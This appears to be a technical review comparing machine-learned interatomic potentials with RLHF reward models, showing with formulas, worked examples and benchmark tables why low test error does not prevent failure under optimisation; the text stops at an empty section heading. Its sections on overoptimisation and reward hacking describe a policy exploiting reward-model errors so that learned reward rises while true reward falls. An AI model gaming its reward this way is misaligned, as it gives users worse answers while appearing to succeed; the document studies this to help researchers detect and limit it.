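# Low test error and failure under optimisation in machine-learned interatomic potentials and reward models

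## How potentials and reward models are trained, tested and used

A machine-learned interatomic potential is a model trained on quantum-mechanical calculations to predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the force on each atom. Chemists and materials scientists use potentials to run molecular dynamics simulations, which move atoms in many small time steps according to the forces on them. The standard test of a potential is its error on structures left out of the training data. A potential with a very low error can still produce a simulation that becomes physically impossible. In the benchmark *Forces are not Enough* (2022), by Fu, Wu and colleagues, a potential called GemNet-T had an average force error of only 0.7 meV/Å (milli-electronvolts per ångström) on liquid water, yet its simulations stayed physically possible for about 25 of the intended 500 picoseconds.

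A reward model is trained on human or AI judgements to score a language model's answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), AI developers use these scores to train the language model to give answers that people prefer. The standard test of a reward model is its accuracy on held-out pairs of answers, meaning how often it gives the preferred answer the higher score. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) used a synthetic setting and found only a weak positive correlation between this accuracy and the performance of the resulting language model, and that reward models of similar accuracy could produce language models of quite different quality.

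### Potentials

Quantum mechanics assigns an energy to every arrangement of a set of atoms. Write E(r) for that energy, where r lists the positions of all the atoms, three coordinates each. (The energy also depends on which elements the atoms are, but that stays fixed during a simulation.) The force on the atoms is the negative gradient of the energy:

F(r) = −∇E(r)

The force on each atom therefore points in the direction in which moving that atom would lower the energy fastest, and is larger where the energy changes more steeply.

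The usual way to compute E and F is density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical method that requires computation proportional to the cube of the number of electrons, as Fu, Wood and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning Smooth and Expressive Interatomic Potentials for Physical Property Prediction*. Potentials exist to reduce this computation. *Benchmarking Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials for Dynamical Stability in Inorganic Semiconductor Nanocrystals* (2026) reports that, for a cadmium selenide cluster of 149 atoms, each simulation step takes about 20 seconds with DFT and 6 to 65 milliseconds with a potential. At those rates, half a million steps would take nearly four months with DFT and between about 50 minutes and nine hours with a potential.

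A potential is a flexible function, nowadays often a neural network, that stands in for E. Its training data are reference calculations: arrangements of atoms for which someone has run DFT, or another costly quantum method, and recorded the energy and the forces. For a material with three or four elements, Jacobs, Morgan and colleagues (2025), in *A practical guide to machine learning interatomic potentials*, estimate very roughly that a good fit takes a thousand energies and a hundred thousand forces. Forces are plentiful because each calculation yields one energy but a force on every atom. Training adjusts the function's parameters to reduce the mismatch on both. Ananth and Yue (2026), in *On the Theoretical Limits of Learning Unconstrained Interatomic Potentials*, write the quantity to minimise as the average, over arrangements, of

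|Ê(r) − E(r)|² + λ‖F̂(r) − F(r)‖²

where the hats mark predictions and λ sets how much the forces count relative to the energies. Most potentials obtain F̂ by differentiating Ê. Some models predict the forces through a separate output instead, which is faster, but those forces need not be the gradient of any energy at all, and a simulation that follows them can gain or lose energy from nowhere.

Developers test a potential on reference data held back from training, commonly about 20% of the total. The most important measure here is the force error, the mean absolute difference between predicted and reference forces. Some papers instead report a root-mean-square error, which gives large misses more weight. Jacobs and colleagues regard 20 to 40 meV/Å as typical of a very good fit, and mention nominally successful potentials with errors of 100 to 200 meV/Å. An error of 0.7 meV/Å is small by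 comparison, although the achievable error varies considerably between materials.

Held-out structures usually come from the same source as the training structures. When that source is a reference simulation saved at short intervals, as it often is, a random split puts near-copies of the training structures into the test set. Jacobs and colleagues call this the "twin" problem and warn that it makes the measured error too low. They recommend testing on new conditions, such as a different temperature or a much later stretch of the simulation. The water data behind the GemNet-T figure are at risk of this problem because the 100,000 structures were saved every 10 femtoseconds from one simulation and split at random.

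Molecular dynamics then uses the potential in a loop. The program computes the predicted force on each atom and divides it by the atom's mass to get an acceleration. It moves each atom the distance it would travel in a femtosecond or two (a femtosecond is 10⁻¹⁵ seconds), then computes the forces for the new arrangement. A thermostat, which is an extra term in the equations of motion, holds the temperature near a chosen value. At one femtosecond per step, a 500-picosecond simulation takes 500,000 steps. No reference calculation enters the loop, so nothing corrects a wrong force, and the positions it produces become the next input.

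Nobody runs such a simulation to find out where a particular atom will be. Its product is a set of averages, or observables, that scientists can compare with measurements. One is the radial distribution function, which describes how the density of atoms varies with distance from a given atom; in a liquid it shows the shells of neighbours around each molecule. Another is the diffusivity, which describes how fast particles wander. For a simulation of length t,

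D = (mean squared displacement) / 6t

in the limit of large t. Structural averages such as the radial distribution function are meaningful because a long enough simulation at temperature T should visit arrangements with the frequencies of the Boltzmann distribution, in which the probability of r is proportional to exp(−E(r)/kT), with k a physical constant. What the user needs from a potential is that the simulation sample this distribution correctly, and the force error measures something else, if something related.

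A simulation is unstable once it enters states that are physically impossible under its conditions, such as a water molecule breaking up at room temperature. Researchers have to turn this into a rule that a program can check, and their rules differ. For small molecules, Fu and colleagues, in *Forces are not Enough*, call a simulation unstable when any bond length differs from its normal value by more than 0.5 Å. For water, they compute radial distribution functions over one-picosecond windows and compare them with the reference curves. They call the simulation unstable when the total deviation passes a threshold, which they set loosely to catch only breakdowns from which the simulation cannot recover. Simulation stability is the time until a simulation becomes unstable, and it limits what researchers can measure. For example, Fu and colleagues compute the diffusivity of water only from runs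 that stay stable for at least 100 picoseconds, so a run that fails earlier yields no diffusivity value.

Eastman, Pretti and Markland (2026), in *Accuracy and Efficiency Benchmarks of Pretrained Machine Learning Potentials for Molecular Simulations*, use a different screen. They simulate a molecule in water for 100,000 steps at 400 K, a temperature chosen to expose weaknesses quickly. They look for temperature spikes and check at the end whether any covalent bond has stretched by more than 0.5 Å. When Jacobs and colleagues describe simulations as stable, they mean runs of tens of nanoseconds, which are at least a hundred times longer. A claim that a potential is stable is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the run length, temperature and threshold.

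### Reward models

A language model answers a prompt x by sampling from a probability distribution over possible answers y. Reinforcement learning researchers call this distribution a policy, and commonly use the word for the language model itself.

A reward model is trained on preference pairs. An annotator sees a prompt with two answers and marks the better one, which people often find much easier than writing an ideal answer (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026). Their survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. The prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One answer says only "Jacob Zuma"; the other names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the second. The record holds only that choice, not how much better the answer was or whether the correct name or the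 advice to check decided it.

The reward model is usually a pretrained language model with a single numerical output in place of its final, word-predicting layer. It maps a prompt and an answer to a score r(x, y). To fit the scores to the recorded choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that the probability of a judge preferring answer a to answer b depends only on the difference between their scores:

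P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. This is the same as minimising the average of the Bradley-Terry loss,

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

If the two answers have equal scores, the model gives each a probability of one half and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer leads by 2 points, its probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13; if it trails by 2 points, the loss is 2.13. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt changes nothing, so a score has no meaning except relative to other scores. (Energies have a similar freedom, since a constant added to E leaves every force as it was.)

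Developers then measure preference accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the reward model gives the preferred answer the higher score. Random guessing would score 50%. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), a comparison of human and AI feedback, uses this definition on held-out human preferences and cautions that accuracy may not reflect how effective a reward model is in training. Accuracy is also limited because it ignores margins. Scoring a terrible answer far above a good one lowers it by the same amount as getting a near tie the wrong way round.

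The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n: draw n answers from the policy and keep the one with the highest score. The policy's parameters do not change, but the distribution of the answers that a user receives does. Researchers measure how far it has moved with the KL divergence, the average, over answers from the new distribution, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old. For best-of-n, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use the formula

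KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

which gives about 1.8 for n = 16 and about 5.9 for n = 1,000. The divergence grows slowly, because each further unit of it takes nearly three times as many samples.

In reinforcement learning the policy itself changes. It produces answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The altered policy then produces the next batch. Left to itself, this process can carry the policy far from where it began and into answers that exploit weaknesses of the reward model, so developers commonly subtract a penalty for distance. Liu and colleagues write the objective as maximising, on average over prompts,

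(average of r(x, y)) − τ · KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

where a larger τ keeps the policy closer to its start. The ideal solution is an exponential tilt of the starting policy, in which every answer's original probability is proportionally larger or smaller by a factor exp(r(x, y)/τ).

Developers want to know whether a reward model will produce a good language model when used in training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) describes this as the ultimate test, but says it is too slow and expensive to run for every candidate because each trial requires training and evaluating a language model. Developers therefore use preference accuracy on a fixed benchmark as a cheaper substitute.

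### Fixed tests and moving inputs

The two procedures share a weakness. Developers test each model on a fixed set of examples, then use it on examples that its own outputs help to choose. A potential's forces determine the next arrangement of atoms. A reward model's scores determine which answer best-of-n selects, or which kinds of answer the policy will produce more often. In both cases, the held-out error measures the model's accuracy on data like the test examples, but the user also depends on coverage, meaning how well those data represent the states or answers that the whole process produces.

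Some researchers try to narrow this gap by changing the examples on which they test reward models. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports accuracy separately for answers sampled from the policy before training and for answers from an existing dataset. The policy's answers are closer to what the reward model will have to score, but only early in training, because the policy changes as it learns.

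The word "optimisation" describes the use of reward models better than it describes simulation with potentials. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning search for high scores. A simulation at constant temperature moves through many arrangements of atoms, favouring low-energy ones more strongly at lower temperatures, but it does not search for the lowest energy. Chemists also use potentials to minimise energy directly, in a procedure called relaxation, where a program moves atoms along the predicted forces until the energy stops falling.

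The failures also differ in how easily they can be detected. Researchers can detect an unstable simulation by inspecting bond lengths, temperatures and radial distribution functions, and they need no new reference calculation to see that a molecule has broken apart. Overoptimisation is the stage at which the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward, the quality that the reward model is meant to measure, falls. It looks like success from the training signal alone, so detecting it requires an independent measure of the true reward. Because human labels are expensive, experimenters often use the score of another, fixed reward model instead. Gao and colleagues call this the "gold" reward model and also use it to label the training pairs.

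In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert distinguishes overoptimisation from ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new examples of the same task. In overoptimisation, Lambert says, the policy does improve its score on the proxy, but the proxy is not quite the right measure. This describes chatbots in use fairly well, because annotators' choices in a controlled setting may not match what users want. It fits experiments with a gold reward model less well. Their labels come from the true reward by construction, so any gap between learned and true reward is an error in learning from those labels. Potentials are open to both kinds of error, since DFT can describe nature inaccurately and a potential can fail to reproduce DFT. Eastman and colleagues set aside the first kind by treating DFT as exact, much as experiments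 with a gold reward model set aside the question of what people really want.

"Stable under optimisation" has to be defined separately for potentials and reward models. A potential is stable under optimisation if simulations that follow its forces stay within given physical limits for a given length of time at a given temperature. A reward model is stable under optimisation if the true reward does not fall as the learned reward rises, up to a given n in best-of-n sampling or a given KL divergence from the initial policy. Neither property guarantees a good result. A stable simulation can still produce the wrong radial distribution function, and a policy's true reward can stay flat while its learned reward rises.

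## Why a small average error can permit failure

The held-out error of a potential or a reward model is an average in which every test example counts equally. But when the model is used to run a simulation or train a policy, its error on each outcome changes that outcome's probability, in the idealised case by a factor exponential in the error. A large error on rare outcomes can therefore determine the result while barely changing the average.

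### The error enters through an exponential

Since r will stand for a reward below, let x now stand for an arrangement of atoms, so that the Boltzmann distribution is p(x) ∝ exp(−E(x)/kT). A long enough simulation with a learned energy Ê samples a different distribution p̂, which has Ê in place of E. Let δ(x) = Ê(x) − E(x) be the error. Because exp(−Ê/kT) equals exp(−E/kT) times exp(−δ/kT),

p̂(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(−δ(x)/kT)

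At 300 K, kT is about 26 meV. If a potential underestimates the energy of an arrangement by one kT, that arrangement becomes 2.7 times as probable relative to arrangements without error. For an error of 5 kT the factor is 148, and for 10 kT it is about 22,000.

Chemists already use this relation. In *Uncertainty estimation for molecular dynamics and sampling*, Imbalzano, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) simulated water with the average of four potentials, then weighted each saved arrangement by the exponential of an energy difference to work out what a single potential would have produced. For the potential they checked in detail, the reweighted radial distribution function matched the one from a separate simulation. *Benchmarking short-range machine learning potentials for atomistic simulations of metal/electrolyte interfaces* (2026) applies the technique to ion densities, using one 2-nanosecond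 run instead of a separate run with each potential. Reweighting works less well when the potentials disagree strongly, because a few arrangements then carry nearly all the weight. According to Imbalzano and colleagues, the statistical error of exact reweighting grows exponentially with the variance of the energy difference, which rises with system size.

For a reward model, fix one prompt and let π(y) be the probability that the starting policy gives answer y. Write r(y) for the learned reward and h(y) for the true reward. With β = 1/τ, so that a larger β means a weaker penalty, the KL-penalised objective for a candidate policy μ is

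(average of r under μ) − (1/β) · KL(μ ‖ π)

The exponential tilt of the starting policy is π_r(y) = π(y) · exp(βr(y)) / Z_r, where Z_r makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting this into the objective gives

(1/β) · log Z_r − (1/β) · KL(μ ‖ π_r)

The first term is the same for every μ. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so π_r is the only optimal policy. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this optimum as the starting policy updated using evidence from the reward. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, points out that physicists call the same distribution Boltzmann or Gibbs, and that several research communities rediscovered it independently.

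Training on the true reward would lead to the ideal policy, π_h ∝ π · exp(βh). Dividing one expression by the other gives

π_r(y) ∝ π_h(y) · exp(β(r(y) − h(y)))

which has the same form as the result for potentials.

| | Potential | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | arrangement of atoms x | answer y |
| Learned score | −Ê(x) | r(y) |
| True score | −E(x) | h(y) |
| Sensitivity to the score | 1/kT, set by the temperature | β, chosen by the developer |
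| Starting distribution | equal weight for all arrangements | starting policy π |
| Distribution without error | Boltzmann distribution p | ideal policy π_h |
| Factor due to error | exp(−δ/kT) | exp(β(r − h)) |

If a potential overestimates every energy by 10 kT, its mean absolute error at 300 K is about 260 meV, but a simulation using it still samples the right distribution because a constant error cancels. Errors do harm when they differ between outcomes.

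### A rare region with a large error

Suppose a group of atomic arrangements has a true probability of 0.001, and a potential makes their energy too low by 10 kT (0.2585 eV at 300 K) but is exact for all others. On test structures from the true distribution, the mean absolute energy error is 0.001 × 258.5 meV, or about 0.26 meV. In a simulation that uses this potential, the group's equilibrium weight is 0.001 × e¹⁰ ≈ 22.03, against 0.999 for all other arrangements. At equilibrium, the simulation therefore spends 22.03 / (22.03 + 0.999), or about 96%, of its time in that group.

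Errors of these sizes are realistic. In *Contrastive Regularization of Machine Learning Potentials*, Tzivrailis, Sotiropoulos and colleagues (2026) trained a potential for ethanol with a held-out energy error of 0.01 kcal/mol, about 0.4 meV. But its sampled energies fell as much as about 10 kcal/mol below the lowest reference energies, or nearly 8 kT at their simulation temperature.

The force error may not reveal the problem either, because a constant offset leaves the forces inside the region exactly right and makes them wrong only at its edge, where the energy drops. A root-mean-square energy error would be more sensitive, since this region alone would bring it to 8.2 meV. But any such measure needs test structures from the region. A test set of a thousand independent structures contains one from the region on average, and about 37% of such sets contain none.

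The problem is worse for rarer regions. A simulation spends half its time in a region with a small true probability p if the region's predicted energy is too low by about kT · ln(1/p). This error adds only p · kT · ln(1/p) to the mean absolute error. For p = 0.001, the required error is 6.9 kT, which adds 0.18 meV to the average. For a probability of one in a million, the required error doubles to 13.8 kT, but its contribution to the average falls by a factor of 500, to 0.0004 meV. Therefore, no mean absolute error above zero is small enough to rule out this failure on its own.

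The sign of the error matters. If the potential had made the same region's energy 10 kT too high, the mean absolute error would be the same, but the simulation would only miss a region where it should have spent 0.1% of its time.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple model in which the starting policy rarely gives bad answers but the reward model overrates them. In the reward example, which follows this model, good answers have a true and a learned reward of 0. Bad answers have a total starting probability of 0.001, a true reward of −1 and a learned reward of +1. At β = 10, the bad answers have weight 0.001 × e¹⁰, as in the case of the potential, and the trained policy gives a bad answer about 96% of the time. The ideal policy would give one about once in 22 million answers.

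| β | Share of bad answers | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting policy) | 0.1% | +0.001 | −0.001 |
| 2 | 0.7% | +0.007 | −0.007 |
| 5 | 13% | +0.13 | −0.13 |
| 10 | 96% | +0.96 | −0.96 |

Only about 0.2% of pairs of answers from the starting policy contain one good and one bad answer, and the reward model misranks these pairs and no others. But because all the good answers are tied, these are also the only pairs with a correct order, so a test on untied pairs would reveal the error immediately. The example is more realistic if the good answers differ slightly in quality and the reward model judges these differences correctly. If their rewards follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, the preference accuracy is about 99.8%, and the learned and true rewards have a correlation of 0.82 under the starting policy. At β = 10, the trained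 policy still gives bad answers 93% of the time.

Best-of-n sampling amplifies the same error more slowly. A bad answer is selected whenever at least one appears among the n samples, which happens 1.6% of the time for n = 16 and 63% of the time for n = 1,000. Selecting from n samples cannot make an answer more than n times as probable as before, however badly the reward model overrates it. The exponential tilt has no such limit, because its factor grows with the size of the error as well as with β.

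### What a small error can guarantee

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang et al., 2025) studies reward learning in general and measures failure by regret, the true reward lost by optimising the learned reward instead of the true one. It proves that a low enough expected test error guarantees low worst-case regret. It also proves that, for any fixed expected test error, there are realistic data distributions under which a reward model with that error can produce a policy with large regret.

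These results are compatible because "sufficiently low" depends on the data distribution. Suppose a prompt has one good answer and one bad answer, whose true rewards differ by 1, and the policy is trained without any penalty, so it picks the answer with the higher learned reward. If the bad answer makes up 0.001 of the test data, the smallest mean absolute error that can cause failure is 0.001, which occurs when the reward model overrates the bad answer by 1. Any reward model with a smaller error is safe. But a mean error of 0.001 is no longer safe if the bad answer makes up only 0.0001 of the data, since the model could then overrate it by as much as 10. A language model can produce an enormous number of answers, most of them with tiny probabilities, so the safe threshold is probably far below any error developers can achieve.

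Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems persist when training includes the kind of regularisation used in RLHF. The worked example had a KL penalty throughout. A stronger penalty, such as β = 2, would have kept the share of bad answers below 1%. But how strong the penalty must be depends on how rare the bad answers are and how much the reward model overrates them, and a developer knows neither in advance.

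For potentials, Ananth and Yue prove a related result. They construct smooth potentials whose energy and force errors shrink exponentially as the number of atoms grows, while the overlap between the sampled and true distributions falls almost to zero. Their assumptions are fairly mild. The true distribution must concentrate within a region whose radius grows with the square root of the number of coordinates, and the energy there must grow in proportion to the size of the system. The construction adds a wide well to the learned energy just outside that region. The well is only a few kT deep per atom, but a configuration's Boltzmann weight depends exponentially on the total energy. In a system of 1,000 atoms, an offset of 0.26 meV per atom adds up to 10 kT at room temperature.

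Most potentials are built to compute an atom's energy from its neighbourhood and to give the same energy when the whole system rotates. Ananth and Yue show that, under further assumptions, the mismatch can persist despite these restrictions. For example, a potential can give a competing crystal structure a slightly wrong energy per atom. As the simulated system grows, the error per atom stays the same, but the sampled distribution moves towards complete mismatch. This is a concern for users who train on small systems and simulate large ones.

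These are worst-case results, and as Ananth and Yue acknowledge, they do not imply that any particular potential fails. Tzivrailis and colleagues make the stronger claim that false minima are a statistical inevitability, because the fraction of possible arrangements that a finite dataset covers shrinks exponentially as atoms are added. Their argument establishes that minimising squared error on the data does nothing to prevent false minima elsewhere, but not that every trained network has false minima that a simulation could reach, because the network's architecture also restricts its predictions away from the data.

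Some error bounds do protect against failure. Ananth and Yue measure the mismatch between the potential's distribution and the true one by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to the same event. If the energy error is at most ε everywhere, this distance is at most 1 − exp(−2ε/kT). A bound of 0.1 kT limits the difference to 18 percentage points, but a bound of 1 kT allows 86. A less demanding condition is that the potential is accurate where the true distribution has nearly all its probability, and that its energy elsewhere is not far below the true energy, though it may be far above. Neither condition follows from a low average error.

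Dandapanthula and colleagues give a bound for reward models that separates the measured error from the part that a test can miss. Let ρ be the distribution of the answers that people have labelled. Then

regret ≤ (β/2) × coverage factor × Var_ρ(h − r)

Regret here means the shortfall on the KL-penalised objective computed with the true reward. This shortfall equals KL(π_r ‖ π_h)/β. The last term is the variance of the reward error over the labelled distribution. Optimising each reward on the straight line from r to h gives a set of policies. The coverage factor is the largest ratio, over all these policies and all answers, of an answer's probability under the policy to its probability under ρ.

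In the proof, the divergence between the trained and ideal policies equals β² times a weighted integral of the error variance under each policy on that line, with weights that add up to one half. The coverage factor limits how much larger each of these variances can be than the variance under ρ. Dandapanthula and colleagues assume a finite set of possible answers, training that reaches the exact tilt, and a distribution ρ that includes every answer the starting policy can give. They assume nothing about how the developers fitted the reward model.

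In the worked example at β = 10, with labels on answers from the starting policy, the error variance is only 0.004. Training makes bad answers 957 times as probable, so the coverage factor is 957 and the bound is about 19. The actual regret is 1.6, so the bound is valid but loose. If half of the labelled answers are bad instead, the coverage factor falls to 2, the variance rises to 1, and the bound is 10. The reward model and the trained policy are unchanged, but a developer can now detect the problem from the measured error.

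The coverage factor depends on the true reward, so nobody can calculate it from a test set alone. Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore design a method for choosing which answers to label. They also calculate how inefficient it can be to label the starting policy's own answers instead. Suppose K equally rare bad answers have total probability ε, and each label corrects the reward of only one answer. Correcting them all takes on the order of (K/ε) · log K labels on answers from the starting policy, compared with K · log K for the best possible choice. With ε = 0.001, using the starting policy's answers takes about a thousand times as many labels.

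Developers can also control coverage by restricting how far the policy moves. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define a proxy reward as one that correlates with the true reward under a starting policy. They say reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than under that policy. They prove that a suitable penalty for distance from the starting policy gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward, and they argue for penalising the χ² divergence instead of the KL divergence. The χ² divergence is the average, under the starting policy, of the squared ratio of new to old probability, minus one.

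The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality helps to explain their preference. When the policy moves from π to μ, the average reward error can change by at most

√(χ²(μ ‖ π) · Var_π(r − h))

In the worked example, raising β from 5 to 10 multiplies the KL divergence by about 13, from 0.5 to 6.4, and the χ² divergence by about 55, from 16 to 914. The KL divergence uses the logarithm of the probability ratio, so it responds weakly when a rare answer becomes hundreds of times more probable.

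### Where the parallel stops

The Boltzmann formula describes a simulation that runs indefinitely and follows the learned energy exactly. Many simulations fail much earlier, for reasons the formula leaves out. If two atoms come too close and the potential predicts an extreme force, the program can move them far in one step, to an arrangement even less like the training data. Imbalzano and colleagues observe that simulations entering unfamiliar regions often become unstable very quickly. Smaller force errors can also accumulate from step to step.

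Potentials that predict forces directly may have no Ê to put into the formula. Ananth and Yue cite a construction in which an error confined to a narrow cone of directions pushes the simulated system to infinity, even without a false minimum.

The formula can also exaggerate the danger, because a simulation has to cross the energy barrier around a false minimum before it can fall in. The 96% in the worked example applies at equilibrium, and a run of 500 picoseconds might never enter the region. Slow movement can also cause failure. Ananth and Yue construct potentials that have almost the right equilibrium distribution but trap a simulation near its starting point for a time that grows exponentially with the number of atoms. This happens even when the simulation starts from a training structure and the potential matches the energy and force of every training structure exactly.

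Reinforcement learning has similar limits. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that PPO and similar algorithms optimise approximations of the KL-penalised objective, so a trained policy may not reach the exact tilt that maximises it. The algorithm must also sample an answer before it can reinforce it. If bad answers have a total probability of 0.001 under the starting policy, ten thousand samples will include about ten of them. If that probability is one in a billion, training may never sample one, even where the exact tilt would give bad answers most of the probability.

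Finally, test data for potentials and reward models usually come from different distributions. Test structures for a potential often come from a reference simulation at the temperature of interest, so they approximate samples from p, the distribution the user wants. Preference data contain answers from existing language models, as Liu and colleagues describe. Nobody can collect answers from the ideal policy, because producing that policy would require the true reward.

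As a result, a reward model that scores rare test examples too low can prevent most of the improvement that training could have achieved, while the same error is nearly harmless in a potential tested on equilibrium structures. Suppose the rare answers are excellent, with a true reward of +1, and the reward model scores them 0 like all the others. The mean absolute error is again just 0.001. At β = 10, the ideal policy would give an excellent answer about 96% of the time, but the trained policy still gives one 0.1% of the time. If a potential instead misses a region with probability 0.001 under p, the simulation loses only that 0.1%.

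## Simulation tests that compare force error with stability

The worst-case results show that an accurate potential can fail, but not how often the potentials that chemists train do fail, or whether those with lower force errors fail less often. To test this, researchers train several potentials on the same data, measure their force errors, then run simulations with each one and record how long the simulations last. *Forces are not Enough*, the 2022 benchmark by Fu and colleagues, put many potentials through the same tests, whereas earlier studies had mostly run a single potential on a single system.

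### Nine potentials on four kinds of system

Fu and colleagues trained nine neural-network potentials, all popular in earlier comparisons of force error. Seven of them derive the forces from a predicted energy, while ForceNet and GemNet-dT predict forces directly. The systems ranged from single molecules to a solid:

| System | Atoms | Temperature | Length of each run | Runs per potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
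| Four organic molecules, each simulated alone | 9–21 | 500 K | 300 ps | 5 |
| Liquid water | 192 | 300 K | 500 ps | 5 |
| Alanine dipeptide, a small peptide | 22 | 300 K | 5,000 ps | 6 |
| LiPS, a solid that conducts lithium ions | 83 | 520 K | 50 ps | 5 |

The reference forces for the organic molecules and LiPS come from quantum-mechanical calculations. For water and alanine dipeptide, Fu and colleagues used classical force fields, which are fixed formulas with fitted parameters. The water data therefore took little computation to produce, and noisy quantum-mechanical labels cannot have caused the failures on water.

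The stability rules are those described earlier, and LiPS uses the water rule with a lower threshold. In the reference data for aspirin and water, natural fluctuations stay well within the thresholds. Every other observable comes from only the stable part of a run, so a potential that fails early can still score well on structural observables.

The table gives results for water, with 10,000 structures for training and validation, and for naphthalene, one of the molecules. Force errors are in meV/Å, and stable times are averages over five runs. The structural error is the total deviation of the oxygen–oxygen radial distribution function from the reference.

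| Potential | Water: force error | Water: stable time (of 500 ps) | Water: structural error | Naphthalene: force error | Naphthalene: stable time (of 300 ps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GemNet-T | 0.7 | 25 | 0.22 | 1.5 | 8 |
| GemNet-dT | 1.3 | 7 | 0.42 | 1.9 | 25 |
| DimeNet | 1.4 | 30 | 0.27 | 5.7 | 85 |
| NequIP | 1.5 | 500 | 0.06 | 1.1 | 300 |
| PaiNN | 5.1 | 12 | 0.30 | 3.8 | 300 |
| DeepPot-SE | 5.8 | 247 | 0.07 | 13.4 | 246 |
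| SchNet | 9.5 | 232 | 0.63 | 22.5 | 18 |
| ForceNet | 10.9 | 7 | 0.79 | 9.9 | 300 |
| SphereNet | 16.1 | 500 | 0.89 | 1.5 | 6 |

Water simulations using the three potentials with the lowest force errors stayed stable for 30 ps or less on average. NequIP, with about twice GemNet-T's force error, completed all five runs. SphereNet also completed all five despite having the largest force error of the nine potentials, but its simulated liquid had the largest structural error, and its diffusivity was off by 2.23 × 10⁻⁹ m²/s, against a reference value of 2.3 × 10⁻⁹ m²/s. On naphthalene, SphereNet had one of the lowest force errors but failed after 6 ps. ForceNet finished every naphthalene run, but its distances between atoms were further from the reference than those from OPLS, a classical force field.

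A rank correlation measures how far two orderings agree, from +1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. If a low force error led to stability, the rank correlation between force error and stable time would be close to −1. Across the nine potentials it is about +0.3 for water, +0.1 for naphthalene and −0.5 for aspirin, the heaviest of the four molecules. With only nine potentials, none of these values is clearly different from zero. Force error tracks structural error better, with a rank correlation of about +0.6 on water. It therefore seems to measure how well a potential describes ordinary liquid water, but it does little to predict what happens when a simulation leaves the ordinary range.

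The potentials differed even more in stability on alanine dipeptide. Its reference simulation included 1,164 water molecules that were left out of the potentials' inputs, so the water's random forces acted as noise in the labels, and every force error was between 215 and 285 meV/Å. NequIP had the lowest error, 215.6, and completed five of its six runs. SchNet's error was less than 1% higher, at 217.0, but all of its runs failed almost immediately. GemNet-T had an error of 233.5 and completed all six. NequIP's one failed run started from a molecular shape that is rare in the training data.

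### How a simulation collapses

Fu and colleagues tracked the largest force on any atom through two failing simulations, one of alanine dipeptide with NequIP and one of water with GemNet-T. Each simulation can run normally for a long time before a few neighbouring atoms move into a physically impossible arrangement. The potential predicts extremely large forces there, which cause large movements in the next steps, and the distortion soon spreads through the whole system. In the water simulations with GemNet-T and DimeNet, the radial distribution functions show atoms much closer together than any pair in the reference simulation.

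A time step that is too long can also make a simulation become unstable, even when the forces are right. Fu and colleagues tested for this by shortening the step for GemNet-T on water. The simulations lasted no longer, so the instability came from the predicted forces.

They also varied the amount of training data for water. Each entry below gives the force error in meV/Å, then the stable time in picoseconds.

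| Potential | 1,000 structures | 10,000 structures | 90,000 structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GemNet-T | 5.0 / 6 | 0.7 / 25 | 0.7 / 20 |
| DimeNet | 3.5 / 4 | 1.4 / 30 | 1.7 / 36 |
| SchNet | 13.1 / 175 | 9.5 / 232 | 8.4 / 299 |
| DeepPot-SE | 6.7 / 108 | 5.8 / 247 | 5.9 / 500 |
| NequIP | 1.4 / 500 | 1.5 / 500 | 1.4 / 500 |

More training data did not make simulations with GemNet-T or DimeNet stable. For DeepPot-SE, increasing the training set from 10,000 to 90,000 structures did not change the force error but doubled the stable time, to the full length of the run. Force error alone would not have shown this improvement.

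Near-copies of training structures in the test set (the "twin" problem) might have made the force errors on water too low. Fu and colleagues checked this by training on the first 10,000 structures and testing on the last 10,000, about 800 ps later in the reference simulation. GemNet-T's force error was still 0.7 meV/Å, and its simulations still failed after 21 ps on average. The ranking of the potentials hardly changed. So near-copies do not explain the mismatch between force error and stability, though the later structures are also ordinary liquid water and contain nothing like the distorted arrangements that start a collapse.

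Extra data helped more in simulations of small molecules by Stocker, Gasteiger and colleagues (2022). According to Fu and colleagues, the GemNet potential in that study became more stable as its training set, drawn from a dataset called QM7-x, grew. QM7-x includes high-energy structures, made by distorting molecules along their natural vibrations. The water structures all came from one equilibrium simulation, so adding more of them mostly added detail in a region that the training data already covered. Fu and colleagues suggest that including distorted structures in the training data makes a potential more robust. The contrast between the two studies is consistent with that idea but doesn't prove it, because their molecules and protocols also differed.

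### Results that favour the force error

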